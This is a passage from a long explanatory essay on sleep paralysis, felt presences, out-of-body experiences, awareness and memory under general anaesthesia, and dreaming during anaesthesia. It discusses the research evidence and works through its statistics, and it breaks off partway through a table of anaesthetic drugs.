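Cheyne and colleagues trace the sense of an intruder to the amygdala, which reacts to possible danger before the cortex has identified the source. When a waking person hears a bang, the amygdala triggers a state of alarm, and further sights and sounds quickly confirm the danger or rule it out. On this account, bursts of activity from the brainstem trigger the same alarm in sleep paralysis, although nothing has happened in the room. There is no outside event for the person to check, so the alarm can last for seconds or even minutes. The person feels that something dangerous is near, and may take a shadow for a figure or an ordinary noise for footsteps.

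The brain scans Cheyne and colleagues cite show an active amygdala, but they were taken during ordinary REM sleep, not sleep paralysis. People report fear in only about 30% of dreams, whereas 90% of the students and 98% of the web respondents reported it in sleep paralysis. An active amygdala can't be the whole explanation, or ordinary dreams would be just as frightening. The paralysis itself may add fear, since anyone who wakes up unable to move has reason to be afraid. Other researchers think the presence comes from social imagery, the brain's picturing of other people, rather than from an alarm.

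The explanation of the pressure on the chest is better grounded, because laboratories have measured the muscle atonia it depends on. The diaphragm keeps working in REM sleep, but the chest muscles contribute less and breathing becomes shallow. A person who tries to take a deep breath finds that the chest won't respond, and may feel the resistance as a weight. Slack throat muscles narrow the airway, which could explain the choking. *Situational factors affecting sleep paralysis* adds that the heart presses harder on the lungs when people lie on their backs. Breathing problems can also affect dreams. Cheyne and colleagues cite a 1965 case in which a sleeper whose breathing had stopped during REM sleep then reported a dream of being choked in a play.

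The pain some people feel during sleep paralysis is harder to explain. Cheyne and colleagues suggest that the brain keeps sending commands to struggle, gets no signal that the body has moved, and produces painful spasms. They also say that some people may be describing strong pressure as pain.

Cheyne and colleagues propose that the feeling of floating comes from the sense of balance. During REM sleep, the brainstem activates cells that normally respond to head movements, though the head is still. The brain then receives signals of movement along with signals that the body is lying in bed, and they propose that it resolves the conflict by separating the self from the body. All seventeen of their respondents who described seeing themselves saw their body lying in bed, usually from above. None described staying in bed and watching a copy float away, so the experienced self seems to go with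 the movement.

Cheyne and Girard (2009), in *The body unbound*, tested the order of events using ratings from 11,385 web respondents and reports of single episodes from 314 people. The ratings supported a sequence in which people first feel movement, then feel separate from the body, and then see it from outside. This order is a statistical inference from how the ratings relate to each other, and nobody observed it in an episode.

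### Producing the experiences in waking people

In 2006, surgeons in Geneva stimulated points on the brain of a woman with epilepsy to find areas they needed to spare during an upcoming operation. Each time the neurologist Olaf Blanke's team stimulated her left temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, she felt a silent "shadow" behind her (Yong, 2014, *It's Behind You! Robot Creates Feeling of Ghostly Presence*). The shadow lay down when she lay down, and when she sat holding her knees, it did the same. Blanke suspected that her brain was putting her own body in the wrong place.

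His group then tried to produce the feeling in healthy people. Volunteers moved a finger in a device in front of them while a robot behind them made the same movements against their backs. When the two moved together, volunteers felt as if they were stroking their own backs. When the robot lagged by half a second, five volunteers felt that a person was standing behind them and touching them, although they had all seen the robots. Those who felt the presence also judged themselves to be further back in the room, which the team inferred from how long they held down a button while imagining a ball flying to the opposite wall.

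*Neurological and robot-controlled induction of an apparition* (2014) concludes that people feel a presence when they mistake the source of signals from their own body. The evidence includes findings from patients with damage to brain areas that combine touch, movement and the sense of position.

Albert, Potheegadoo and colleagues (2024), in *Numerosity estimation of virtual humans as a digital-robotic marker for hallucinations*, repeated the robot experiment with 28 healthy people and added a test that did not ask about the presence. After 30 seconds with the robot, participants saw a virtual room containing five to eight people for a fifth of a second and estimated how many there were. Their estimates were higher after delayed touches than after simultaneous ones, but this did not happen when the room contained objects instead of people. The effect was small, but a participant trying to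 please the researchers would have had trouble faking it. On a questionnaire about the presence, the average rating was 2.29 with the delay and 1.50 without.

These experiments show that a mismatch between movement and touch can make healthy people feel a presence while awake, but not that it causes the presence in sleep paralysis, where there are no delayed touches. A command to move that produces no movement might have a similar effect, but then the intruder should often copy the sleeper's posture, as the Geneva patient's shadow did. The woman by the Indian patient's bed, however, was standing while he lay down. Explaining sleep paralysis may require both accounts, or the sense of threat may make a vague second body seem like someone with intentions.

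Researchers can also shift where people feel they are. In *Video ergo sum*, Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues (2007) had volunteers watch a virtual body in front of them while what they saw matched what they felt. The volunteers felt that the virtual body was their own and judged themselves to be closer to it than they were. According to a Scientific American report on the experiments, people also drifted towards a mannequin, and the illusion broke if they moved a hand or if the strokes they saw and felt fell out of rhythm.

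Posture matters too. *Common Recruitment of Angular Gyrus in Episodic Autobiographical Memory and Bodily Self-Consciousness* describes an experiment by Ionta and colleagues in which 22 men lay in a scanner and watched an avatar being stroked on the back while a robot stroked their own backs in the same way. About half felt they were looking up, as they were, and the rest felt they were looking down.

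People can also feel that a body is theirs without feeling located in it. In *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 40 people in each main experiment balanced on a wobbling half-ball while watching two avatars wobble in time with them. Participants reported that both avatars were theirs and that their body was in both places, but when their viewpoint was midway between the avatars, most still placed themselves at that midpoint. A person can therefore feel that their body is in one place and they are in another, without anything having left the body.

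These illusions are all much less vivid than an episode in which someone flies out of bed. Electrical stimulation comes closer. Cheyne and Girard describe a patient of Blanke's who felt herself sinking into the bed or falling when the current was weak, and saw her legs and lower trunk from above when it was stronger. These stages resemble the ones Cheyne and Girard inferred from their questionnaires, though she may have seen her body before she felt she had left it.

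### Signals from inside the body

The brain also senses signals from the heart, lungs and other organs, a process called interoception. These signals help to establish the sense of self. The review *Body in memory* (Ren, Gui-Bordeianu and Blanke, 2026) describes experiments in which a virtual body flashed in time with a volunteer's heartbeat. The volunteers came to identify with the virtual body, much as they did when the strokes matched.

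Sleep paralysis involves breathing so much that people who notice bodily signals like breathing more might have it more often or more intensely. Forte, Giaccari and colleagues (2026), in *Prisoners of the Body*, studied 210 Italian adults, a quarter of whom had had at least one episode. Those who had were more aware of subtle bodily cues and used them more to direct their attention and emotions. They also had more symptoms of insomnia, but not poorer sleep quality or more chronic anxiety, which differs from earlier findings.

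The authors call the evidence preliminary, and it comes from only about 50 people with sleep paralysis. Close attention to the body may make someone more likely to notice that their chest won't expand, but a terrifying episode might equally teach a person to watch their body. An attentive person might also be more likely to notice and remember a brief paralysis that someone else would sleep through, in which case bodily awareness would affect how likely people are to report an episode, not how likely they are to have one.

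### The body in dreams

In sleep paralysis, people hallucinate while still perceiving their real bedroom. Dreamers take in very little of the room, yet they usually experience a place, a viewpoint and some sort of body. They also tend to accept what they experience. Cheyne and colleagues note that people are less credulous about sleep paralysis hallucinations. One woman, for example, heard her colleague's bangles but realised that the colleague was away.

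However, a hallucination can be vivid even when the person knows it is unreal. The Geneva patient felt a presence even though her doctors had told her it was not real, and Blanke's volunteers felt one even though they had seen the robot. Lucid dreamers know that a cliff is not real and may still be afraid to jump. Judging that something is unreal and ceasing to perceive it are evidently different processes, and the first does not automatically lead to the second.

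Dreams also offer a way to ask how much of the body's image comes from experience. Diers, Schredl and colleagues (2025), in *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees*, surveyed Germans who had been born without a limb or lost one early in life. They asked how many of their remembered dreams featured an intact body, and compared the answers with those of people who had lost a limb as adults:

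| When the person lost the limb | Number of people | Dreamt at least sometimes of an intact body |
|---|---|---|
| Born without it | 50 | 30% |
| Up to age 2 | 35 | 31% |
| Age 3 to 4 | 34 | 56% |
| Age 5 to 6 | 38 | 53% |
| After age 18 | 1,533 | 75% |

The increase around the age of three suggests that dreams draw on a remembered body. But people born without a limb could not remember how their body looked in an average of 70% of their dreams, compared with 36% for people who lost a limb as adults. Some of the difference may come from what people notice or recall, and the survey asked about dreams in general, not about a particular dream on waking.

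The 15 people born without a limb who dreamt of an intact body are more puzzling, since they had never had one. They may have inherited a model of an intact body, or learnt it by watching others. Similarly, Diers and colleagues cite two studies in which people paralysed in the legs from birth mainly recalled dreams in which they were not disabled. According to *Hearing impairment and nightmares*, Voss and colleagues found that such people described movement in dreams as often as people without a disability did. People born deaf described hearing and speaking in their dreams.

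By contrast, people blind from birth do not report visual dreams. One explanation is that the brain has its own commands for moving the legs, even if the legs cannot carry them out, but cannot produce sight without having seen. Reports of hearing in dreams are harder to interpret, because someone who has never heard a voice may say "I heard her" to mean that they understood her, and no experimenter can compare the dreamt sound with a real one.

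### The predictive account and its rivals

Many neuroscientists now explain findings like these by proposing that the brain does not build perception from the senses alone. It constantly generates a model of the body and the world, predicts what the senses should detect, and corrects the model when they detect something else. In the simplest version, the brain's estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × prediction + (1 − w) × sensory signal

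The weight w depends on how reliable each source is:

w = reliability of prediction / (reliability of prediction + reliability of signal)

Suppose the prediction has a reliability of 1 and the signal, in good light with open eyes, has a reliability of 9. Then w is 0.1, and what the person sees depends mostly on the senses. If the signal's reliability falls to 0.1 in REM sleep, w rises to about 0.91, and what they see depends mostly on the prediction. These figures are invented, but they show how one process could produce both waking perception and dreams. On this view, a dream is the model running with almost no correction from the senses. In sleep paralysis some correction remains, so the person still sees the real bedroom but mistakes a dim shape by the door for a man.

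*The vestibular component in out-of-body experiences* applies this kind of calculation to the sense of balance. The otoliths, small organs in the inner ear, respond to both gravity and acceleration, so their signals are ambiguous. When someone is lying on their back, the model can wrongly estimate where the self is and whether it is moving. This explanation is more specific than most predictive ones, and it fits the finding that people usually have out-of-body experiences while lying on their backs.

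The main rival to the predictive account is activation-synthesis, which J. Allan Hobson and Robert McCarley proposed in 1977 and Cheyne built on. In this theory, the brainstem produces bursts of nearly random activity, and the cortex tries to turn them into something coherent. Both theories hold that the brain interprets poor evidence, but they differ on where the content of the experience begins. If activation-synthesis is right, the content should follow the pattern of the bursts, so people should feel they are floating when the balance cells fire. The predictive account implies that the content depends more on what the person has learnt to expect, so a similar burst could produce quite different experiences in different people.

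Another rival, the continuity hypothesis, is that dreams reflect the concerns and experiences of waking life. It explains why age at amputation affects how often amputees dream of an intact body, but it doesn't easily explain why some people who have never walked dream of walking. The theory that people are born with a model of the body can explain dreams of walking, but it wrongly predicts that people who lost limbs early dream of an intact body about as often as those who lost them later. Some philosophers argue that dreaming is closer to imagining than to perceiving. That is less plausible for sleep paralysis, when a person can open their eyes and see a hallucinated figure standing in the room they are in.

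The predictive account can accommodate all of these findings, which is a weakness. If amputees dream of a damaged body, it can say that their model has learnt from experience, and if they dream of an intact one, that the model has kept an earlier or inherited prediction. The account becomes testable only when researchers specify beforehand which prediction the brain holds and how reliable that prediction is, as the otolith work begins to do.

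### Demons, ghosts and medical events

Several languages have words that reflect how people have interpreted sleep paralysis. Cheyne and colleagues list the Roman *incubus*, "one who presses", the German *Alpdruck*, or elf pressure, and the Old English *maere*, which survives in "nightmare". In a clinical case on MDedge, a patient believed her episodes were alien abductions, and her psychiatrist considered seizures and false memories before learning that her father and sister had similar sleep disturbances.

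The folklorist David Hufford argued that traditional stories about sleep paralysis, such as those about the incubus, grew out of real experiences that people then tried to explain. Cheyne and colleagues' results support this. Few of their respondents had heard any account of sleep paralysis, scientific or traditional, before it happened to them, yet their experiences fell into the groups that the old stories describe. Thirteen women, who had no incubus story to draw on, used a more familiar one and compared their episode to a sexual assault.

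Culture may still affect the experience itself. A researcher who studied sleep paralysis in six countries over about a decade writes in Scientific American that beliefs about it can "dramatically shape" both its physical and its psychological side. One plausible explanation is that someone who expects a demon is more frightened, sleeps worse for fear of another attack, and wakes more often from REM sleep, which gives sleep paralysis more chances to occur.

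Comparing groups cannot easily isolate the effect of belief, because cultures also differ in sleeping habits, stress and willingness to talk about these experiences. *The incubus phenomenon*, for example, found that 5% of psychiatric inpatients of Western European descent had felt an incubus attack, compared with 16% of other inpatients. Among 606 students in the same study, the rates were about 11% and 13%. If inherited beliefs explained the gap among the patients, the gap among the students would probably be larger than this, unless the students' beliefs were more alike.

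People who believe in the paranormal report more features of every kind in their sleep paralysis episodes than non-believers. They may have richer hallucinations, remember them more fully, or have become believers because of them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs before their first episode, or change the beliefs of people who have frequent episodes and see whether their fear lessens and the episodes become less frequent.

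### What a felt presence is evidence for

When someone reports that a stranger was in the room during sleep paralysis, the report is evidence about both whether they felt a presence and whether a stranger was there. How strongly it supports each claim depends on how much more likely the report is if that claim is true than if it is false.

A report of a presence during sleep paralysis is strong evidence that the person felt one, but weak evidence that anyone was there. If, say, 80% of people who felt a presence would report one, and only 5% of those who didn't would, a report is 16 times as likely from someone who felt a presence as from someone who didn't. But if people also report a presence in half of all episodes when nobody is there, then even if everyone with a real intruder in the room reported one, a report would be only twice as likely with an intruder as without. An intruder who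 was very unlikely before the report would still be very unlikely after it, whether the supposed intruder is a burglar or a demon.

Finding a brain mechanism for a felt presence, such as the amygdala's role, does not settle whether a visitor was there, because the brain must also be active when a visitor is real. But Blanke's patient felt a presence whenever the surgeons applied current, and it moved as she did. The feeling therefore occurs without a visitor, which makes the likelihood ratio low. Something only a visitor could have caused, such as an open window or a missing wallet, would raise the ratio, but a more detailed or confident description of the figure would not.

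### What late questionnaires can and can't support

Questionnaires are a reasonable basis for the claim that sleep paralysis hallucinations come in three groups. Cheyne and colleagues found the same groups in people whose last episode was in the past month and in those whose last episode was longer ago, so forgetting over months does not seem to create the pattern. It could still form in the first minutes after waking, when a frightened person tries to work out what happened.

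The first questionnaires also asked for one rating for all the episodes in a person's life. Someone who felt a presence in one episode and floated in another would give high ratings for both. Cheyne and Girard's 314 volunteers reduced this problem by describing one episode at a time, though on average about 27 and a half hours after it happened. Web respondents were also not typical. Their average fear rating was 6.1, compared with 3.3 among the students, probably because frightened people are more likely to search for an explanation.

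A questionnaire can show that chest pressure and difficulty breathing go together in sleep paralysis, but it can't show why. Cheyne and colleagues expect both the physiology of REM sleep and people's tendency to tell a coherent story to affect which experiences are reported together. Slack chest muscles could cause both sensations, or people who remember a weight on the chest might assume that they couldn't breathe.

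A laboratory experiment could distinguish between these accounts. The Paris patient signalled with his eyes during paralysis, so a volunteer could do the same when the pressure starts, while a belt records chest movement. If the breathing account is right, the signal should tend to come just after a failed attempt at a deep breath.

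## Are patients who remember nothing of an operation unconscious during it?

The man in Paris could signal during sleep paralysis because atonia leaves the eye muscles working, but a surgical patient may have no working muscles to signal with. Halder, Juel and colleagues report in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* that anaesthetists use a muscle relaxant in 62% of general anaesthetics, to position the patient or to make it easier to pass a breathing tube into the windpipe (intubation). The relaxant stops movement but not experience, and it often lasts longer than the anaesthetic, so a patient can be awake and in pain while lying completely still.

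Nearly all patients say afterwards that they remember nothing of the operation. This shows that they were unconscious only if they would have remembered being conscious, and the drugs make that doubtful.

### Amnesia without unconsciousness

People given a small dose of an anaesthetic can often hold a conversation and follow instructions, then remember none of it. A drug can therefore stop the brain from storing an experience while the person is still awake.

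Many anaesthetics strengthen the effect of GABA, the inhibitory transmitter that also helps to produce atonia, by acting on GABA(A) receptors, whose subunits vary across the brain. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, points to receptors in the hippocampus containing the α5 subunit. These contribute to amnesia, an effect that researchers can separate from sedation and loss of consciousness.

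The best evidence that amnesia and sedation depend partly on different receptors comes from mice bred without the α5 subunit. The anaesthetic etomidate makes them as sluggish as ordinary mice, but they go on learning at doses that stop ordinary mice from forming memories. This experiment shows sedation without amnesia, though, and the worry in surgery is amnesia without unconsciousness. People who talk and then forget are more direct evidence for that.

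Halder and colleagues sedated six paralysed volunteers with propofol, and none of them remembered anything from that period, including repeated electrical stimulation of a nerve. The team did not take this as proof that the volunteers had been unconscious, because propofol impairs memory.

### The Brice interview

Researchers usually look for remembered awareness with a short interview devised by Brice and colleagues in 1970. The WFSA, a world federation of anaesthetists' societies, lists five questions:

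1. What was the last thing you remember before you went to sleep?
2. What was the first thing you remember on waking?
3. Did you dream or have any other experience while you were asleep?
4. What was the worst thing about your operation?
5. What was the next worst thing?

The first two questions mark out a gap in memory, and the third invites the patient to describe anything that happened inside it. None of them mentions being awake during surgery, so they are unlikely to suggest it. They test memory, however, and the rate of remembered awareness depends heavily on who asks, when and how often:

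| How researchers found the cases | Rate of remembered awareness |
|---|---|
| Repeated structured interviews (one 2008 study) | 1 in 100 |
| Brice interviews in most studies | 1 to 2 in 1,000 |
| One Brice interview about a month after surgery | 1 in 1,000 |
| Routine quality check the next day, same patients as the row above | 1 in 5,000 |
| Brice questions within a hospital quality programme | 1 in 14,705 |
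| Spontaneous reports to a British national audit | 1 in 19,600 |

The first, second and fifth figures come from the Royal College of Anaesthetists, and the last from a case study by Odor, an anaesthetist in London. The two middle rows are the most informative. *Assessment of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall* (2013) reports that staff found 19 cases among 18,847 patients with the monthly interview, about five times as many as with the routine check. These were the same patients after the same operations, so the difference must come from how staff asked. In the routine check, they asked only whether the patient had any problems with the anaesthetic.

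Some patients do not realise they were aware until days or weeks later, which is one reason a single early interview misses cases. *Incidence of and risk factors for awareness during anaesthesia* (2007) recommends direct questions, more than one interview and a check on whether each account is credible. The check matters because true cases are so rare that a few mistaken reports can be a large share of the total. If 1 patient in 1,000 remembered surgery and another 1 in 1,000 mistook a dream, or a moment in the recovery room, for surgery, half of all the reports would be false.

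Awareness during an operation can do lasting harm. Odor describes a woman of 40 who remembered suffocation and abdominal pain from an operation to remove fibroids and developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The British audit, the fifth National Audit Project (NAP5), found that patients were more distressed by paralysis than by pain, which they at least recognised. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) gives the audit's rates of accidental awareness as 1 in 8,000 when anaesthetists used a muscle relaxant and 1 in 136,000 when they did not.

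### Leaving one hand free

To learn whether patients are aware at the time, researchers need an answer that does not depend on memory. In 1977 the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall described a way to get one during Caesarean sections, now called the isolated forearm technique:

1. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic, and the patient stops responding.
2. A cuff on one arm inflates until blood can no longer pass it. Sanders, Carayannis and colleagues (2021), in *ConsCIOUS-3*, a trial protocol, set the pressure 150 mmHg above the patient's systolic blood pressure.
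3. The anaesthetist injects the muscle relaxant, which reaches every muscle except those beyond the cuff.
4. A researcher holds the patient's free hand and asks them to squeeze.

The cuff can come off once the relaxant has left the blood. The hand can still move while the rest of the body remains paralysed.

A patient who squeezes a hand on request can hear and act, which researchers take as a sign of connected consciousness. Sanders, Tononi and colleagues (2012) reviewed earlier studies and found that the median share of patients who responded was 37%.

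Two large studies then tested patients during routine care. For *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), researchers at six sites gave commands to 260 adults just after intubation, and 12 (4.6%) responded with a squeeze. Five of the 12 squeezed again to say that they were in pain. The responders were younger on average (39 versus 51), and half showed bodily signs of stress, compared with 2.4% of the others. The researchers interviewed 253 of the 260 after surgery, and none remembered anything from it.

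In 2023 Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues reported a second study, restricted to people aged 18 to 40. Of 338 patients, 37 (11%) responded after intubation. The rate was 13% among women and 6% among men. The odds of responding were less than half as high when the anaesthetist kept giving the drug between the first dose and intubation. This suggests that many patients may have responded because a single dose had started to wear off while the anaesthetist waited for the relaxant to work, just before the tube went into the windpipe.

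According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation*, nearly half of those who responded to commands also signalled pain when asked to squeeze twice if they felt any. None of them remembered the commands. Medical Brief reports that an hour after waking, participants tried to recall 16 words they had heard under anaesthesia. One of the 338 clearly remembered the operation itself, which began after the commands.

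How much does a result of 0 out of 37 prove? If each responder had a probability p of remembering the commands, the chance that none of the 37 would do so is

(1 − p)³⁷

When p is 8%, this comes to about 0.05. A higher p would make the result less likely than 1 in 20, so 8% is the 95% upper limit. In the earlier formula for report rates, s was the chance that someone who had an experience later reports it. For volunteers lying awake in a sleep laboratory, s was about 95%. For these patients it was at most 8% and may have been close to zero. If the person who remembered surgery was one of the 37, the upper limit for remembering anything would be about 12%.

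### Why older studies found more responses

Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, combined 22 studies with 1,131 patients, of whom 393 (35%) responded at some point. This is three times the rate Lennertz and colleagues found in young adults and more than seven times the rate in the 2017 study. Sorting the patients by type of study shows where most of the responses came from:

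| Studies | Patients | Responded |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | 385 | 202 (52%) |
| Other surgery, small studies | 486 | 179 (37%) |
| The 2017 study of routine care | 260 | 12 (5%) |

Anaesthetists have traditionally kept doses low in Caesarean sections to protect the baby. Some researchers were testing light or unusual drug combinations. Linassi and colleagues, who saw the drugs and doses but not the results, rated 16 of the 34 regimens as light. In one 1993 study, 23 of 32 women responded during gynaecological surgery under midazolam and alfentanil. Its author called the result "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia.

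Light anaesthesia is not a complete explanation. Response rates across the studies were higher with light anaesthesia, but the difference was not statistically significant, whereas older age and calming medication before surgery were associated with significantly fewer responses during the operation. In many of the older studies, researchers also repeated commands throughout surgery, which gave patients more chances to respond than one test just after intubation. The newer rates are therefore best treated as minimum figures, since a patient who was unresponsive after intubation could have become aware later.

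Response rates varied widely between studies. In one, 29 of 30 patients responded, and in another, none of 68 did. Linassi and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as low, and only seven of the 22 studies were randomised. The 35% comes from a mixture of mostly small studies, so it is a poor estimate of how often patients respond in ordinary practice.

The older studies are more useful on memory. In those that included questions about it, 203 of 485 patients responded to a command, and 30 remembered something of the operation. Five of those 30 were in the study where nobody responded, so at least 178 of the 203 responders (about 88%) remembered nothing, even under light anaesthesia.

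### Does a squeeze show awareness?

Patients might squeeze a hand at the sound of any voice, so Lennertz and colleagues also spoke nonsense statements to them. Thirteen patients squeezed after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If patients had been reacting to voices in general, these 17 should have split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would happen by chance about once in 20 times. This is some evidence that patients understood the command, but it isn't strong. Most of the other responders seem to have squeezed after both, which could mean either a reflex or a confused patient trying to do whatever the voice wanted. On the most sceptical reading, the command produced only nine more responses than the nonsense, equal to 2.7% of all patients.

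Pandit, an anaesthetist in Oxford, reasoned that someone who woke during surgery with one free hand would surely wave it, yet patients in these studies rarely move until somebody speaks to them. When they do move unprompted, the movements are mostly jerks that don't always coincide with anything painful. In a 2015 debate with Russell and Wang, he argued that anaesthesia has degrees and that a squeeze on command may reflect an intermediate state. In that state the patient is still partly awake, and may even be able to remember it later, but is impaired enough for surgery to go ahead.

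Russell and Wang replied that the responses do not fall into such neat types. The technique also prevents fuller responses, since a patient who can move only one hand cannot sit up or shout. They thought it safest to treat any response as awareness, because an anaesthetist who dismisses responses may leave more patients awake.

By 2025 Pandit had himself weakened the argument from stillness. Researchers give commands so often that patients have little time to move unprompted, and he now expects that they would sometimes do so if left alone. Researchers also usually tell patients beforehand that they will be asked to move a hand, so a drowsy patient may wait for the request. In one early case, Tunstall kept a woman largely awake but paralysed during surgery and "conversed" with her through her hand, which would be hard to describe as processing without awareness.

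Pandit raises a harder puzzle for those who trust the technique. Patients who receive no muscle relaxant often move during surgery, but nobody has reported one moving in response to a command. Two studies gave commands to a total of 300 such patients, and none responded. By the calculation used above, the true response rate in such patients is probably below 1%, much lower than the 5% and 11% found after intubation.

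He suggests that paralysis itself rouses the brain. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the cortex, which compares it with feedback from the body. If the muscle doesn't move, the mismatch rouses the cortex. On this account, a fully paralysed patient under light anaesthesia is roused the most. A patient with one free hand is roused enough to understand an instruction but becomes calmer after managing to squeeze. Without a relaxant, a patient twitches and stays asleep.

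This would fit the audit's finding that remembered awareness is 17 times as common with relaxants, but there are simpler explanations. Anaesthetists usually deepen the anaesthetic when they see a patient move, but a paralysed patient cannot give that warning. The 300 patients were also breathing for themselves, generally without a tube in the windpipe, so they did not get the intense stimulus that came just before the commands in the two large studies. Pandit accepts that he built the theory to fit known results and that it does not yet make a testable prediction. He also says that a single study in which unparalysed patients answered commands could undermine it.

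The answers about pain are better evidence of experience than the first squeeze. Some sleepers smile or frown correctly at words without reporting a lucid dream, so people may be able to follow a simple instruction with little or no awareness. A patient who squeezes twice to say that something hurts is describing a feeling. But a patient who keeps squeezing for any reason will seem to say yes. Researchers could reduce this problem by sometimes asking for two squeezes if there is no pain.

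### Pain that patients feel and then forget

The start of anaesthesia provides a test of memory that largely avoids this dispute, because the patient is still awake. Propofol often burns as it enters a vein, a few seconds before the person loses consciousness. Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, followed 1,100 adults at a Brussels hospital. The anaesthetist noted any reaction to the injection, and the next day an interviewer who had not seen those notes asked the patient whether they remembered pain. Of the 1,043 patients interviewed, 102 (9.8%) remembered pain, and their median rating of it was 7 out of 10.

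Anaesthetists had seen a reaction, such as a grimace or a hand pulled away, in 65% of all patients. A reaction did not help to predict who would remember:

| | Remembered pain (102 patients) | Remembered none (941 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Any visible or spoken reaction | 68% | 65% |
| Spoken complaint | 14% | 12% |
| Grimace | 10% | 12% |
| Hand pulled away | 13% | 12% |

Bellouni and colleagues suggest that many of the reactions were reflexes, and that patients lost consciousness before they could store the pain. A reflex could plausibly explain a hand that jerks back, but not a spoken complaint. Of the 130 patients who said that something hurt, 116 (about nine in ten) remembered no pain the next day, which is close to the rate of forgetting in the older forearm studies.

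About a third of those who remembered pain had shown no reaction. Some may have kept still despite the pain, while others may have confused the burning with the needle going in, which 51% of the group rated as equally painful. Both kinds of error could affect the 9.8%, since the interviewers asked only once and asked directly about pain. A patient might also have forgotten by the next day something they could have described an hour after surgery. These possibilities help explain the 116 forgotten complaints only if the patients remembered pain but failed to mention it.

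### What "I remember nothing" is worth

For young adults like those in the study by Lennertz and colleagues, the chance of responding to a command after intubation was 10.9%. Suppose that responders have an 8% chance of remembering it, the highest value that fits the result, and that nobody remembers a command they did not respond to. A patient then says, "I remember nothing." The chance that this patient responded is

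(0.109 × 0.92) / (1 − 0.109 × 0.08) = 10.2%

The report lowers the chance from 10.9% to 10.2%. If responders never remember, it doesn't lower the chance at all, and it would cut the chance by about half only if half of them remembered. "I remember nothing" is therefore very weak evidence that someone was unconscious during anaesthesia.

A patient's report of remembering nothing is better evidence about their memory than about whether they were conscious. It suggests that they have no conscious memory that could distress them, particularly if they repeat it a week later. They may still have implicit memories, which Linassi, Obert and colleagues, in *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia*, distinguish from memories a person can recall. Implicit memories can change later behaviour without being recalled, and researchers have not settled how well anaesthesia prevents them. Many people also care about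 the experience itself, whether or not they remember it. Sanders and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of the public found it unacceptable to be aware during an operation even if they could not recall it afterwards.

If a patient's free hand stays still through repeated commands to move it, that is much better evidence than a lack of memory that the patient was not aware of the operation. The test can mislead if the arm is weak or numbed by the cuff, and it covers only the minutes when someone was giving commands. It also can't rule out dreaming, because a dreamer cut off from the room would not hear the commands.

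## What do reports of dreams under anaesthesia establish?

A patient whose free hand stays still may be dreaming, and some patients describe dreams after they wake. According to *Dreaming under anesthesia*, anaesthetists believed for years that nobody dreamt under a general anaesthetic. When patients reported dreams anyway, anaesthetists at first supposed that these patients had been awake for part of the operation. That explanation fits the dreams poorly, since most are pleasant and resemble ordinary dreams more than surgery.

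*Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviews 157 studies from 1921 to 2024, with 87,866 participants. In large clinical trials, typically 3% to 8% of patients recall a dream, whereas experiments with volunteers often find 40% to 80%. Individual studies of adult patients range from 0% to 95%. Noreika (2011) gave a range of 6% to 53%, so further research has not narrowed the range.

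### Why the rates differ so much

Only 13 of the 141 clinical studies defined a dream. Nearly all of these followed Brice, who defined it as any experience, other than awareness, that the patient recalled and thought had occurred between the start of the anaesthetic and the first moment of consciousness afterwards. Because this definition relies on the patient's opinion about timing, it would include a dream that someone had while dozing in the recovery room but thought had happened during the operation.

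Delay before the interview could explain much of the gap. Suppose that 60% of both volunteers and surgical patients dream, and that every volunteer who dreams reports it, but only 5% of all the patients report a dream. Then 11 out of 12 patients who dreamed would have forgotten it. That is possible, since patients who squeezed a hand on command seldom remembered it afterwards.

Sikka and colleagues favour this explanation, but comparing hospitals with laboratories cannot establish it, because the two settings differ in too many other ways. Laboratory volunteers usually receive one drug, often at a dose that still allows a researcher to rouse them, and the consent process alerts them to the subject of dreams. Patients receive several drugs and wake in a busy room. The 16 experimental studies also share data, so they cover only ten separate groups, with 356 people in all.

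Comparisons between similar patients are more informative. Two studies found more dream reports when staff asked as soon as the breathing tube came out than when they asked in the recovery room. In three others, everyone was questioned within eight minutes, and a few minutes more or less made no difference. Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa (2024), in *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams*, questioned 300 patients in Oman once they were fully awake, and 23 (7.7%) reported a dream.

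Sikka, Ngo and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University tried to raise the rate of dream reports. In *Feasibility of a Multicomponent Protocol to Promote Dreaming during Surgical Anesthesia*, they followed 474 patients having planned operations. Staff told patients that they might dream, used propofol as the anaesthetic they woke from, guided the waking by EEG, tried to leave them undisturbed for at least ten minutes before waking, and asked about dreams as soon as they woke. Of the 452 patients interviewed, 69% reported a dream.

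The review quotes a rate of 93% for this protocol, but that applies only to the 57 patients for whom staff completed every step. Among the other 395, the rate works out to about 66%. According to Stanford University's *Anesthesia dreams show promise for treating PTSD* (2026), the hardest step was keeping an operating room quiet for ten minutes.

These results show that surgical patients can report dreams about as often as volunteers do. They don't show which change mattered, because staff made all the changes together and there was no comparison group. The 57 patients may also have had simpler operations or smoother recoveries than the other patients.

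### Ketamine, propofol and dexmedetomidine

The drug affects both how often people report dreams and what they describe. The rates below are the lowest and highest that Sikka and colleagues found in any study of adults:

| Drug | Patients | Volunteers | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 0–95% | 44–100% | Floating, distorted time and space, leaving the body |
| Propofol | 0–64% | 0–77% | Everyday scenes, often simple and static |
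| Dexmedetomidine | 3–41% | 36–93% | Much like propofol |
| Inhaled anaesthetics | 0–60%, mostly 3–8% | 11–60% (sevoflurane) | Everyday scenes, more eventful with sevoflurane |

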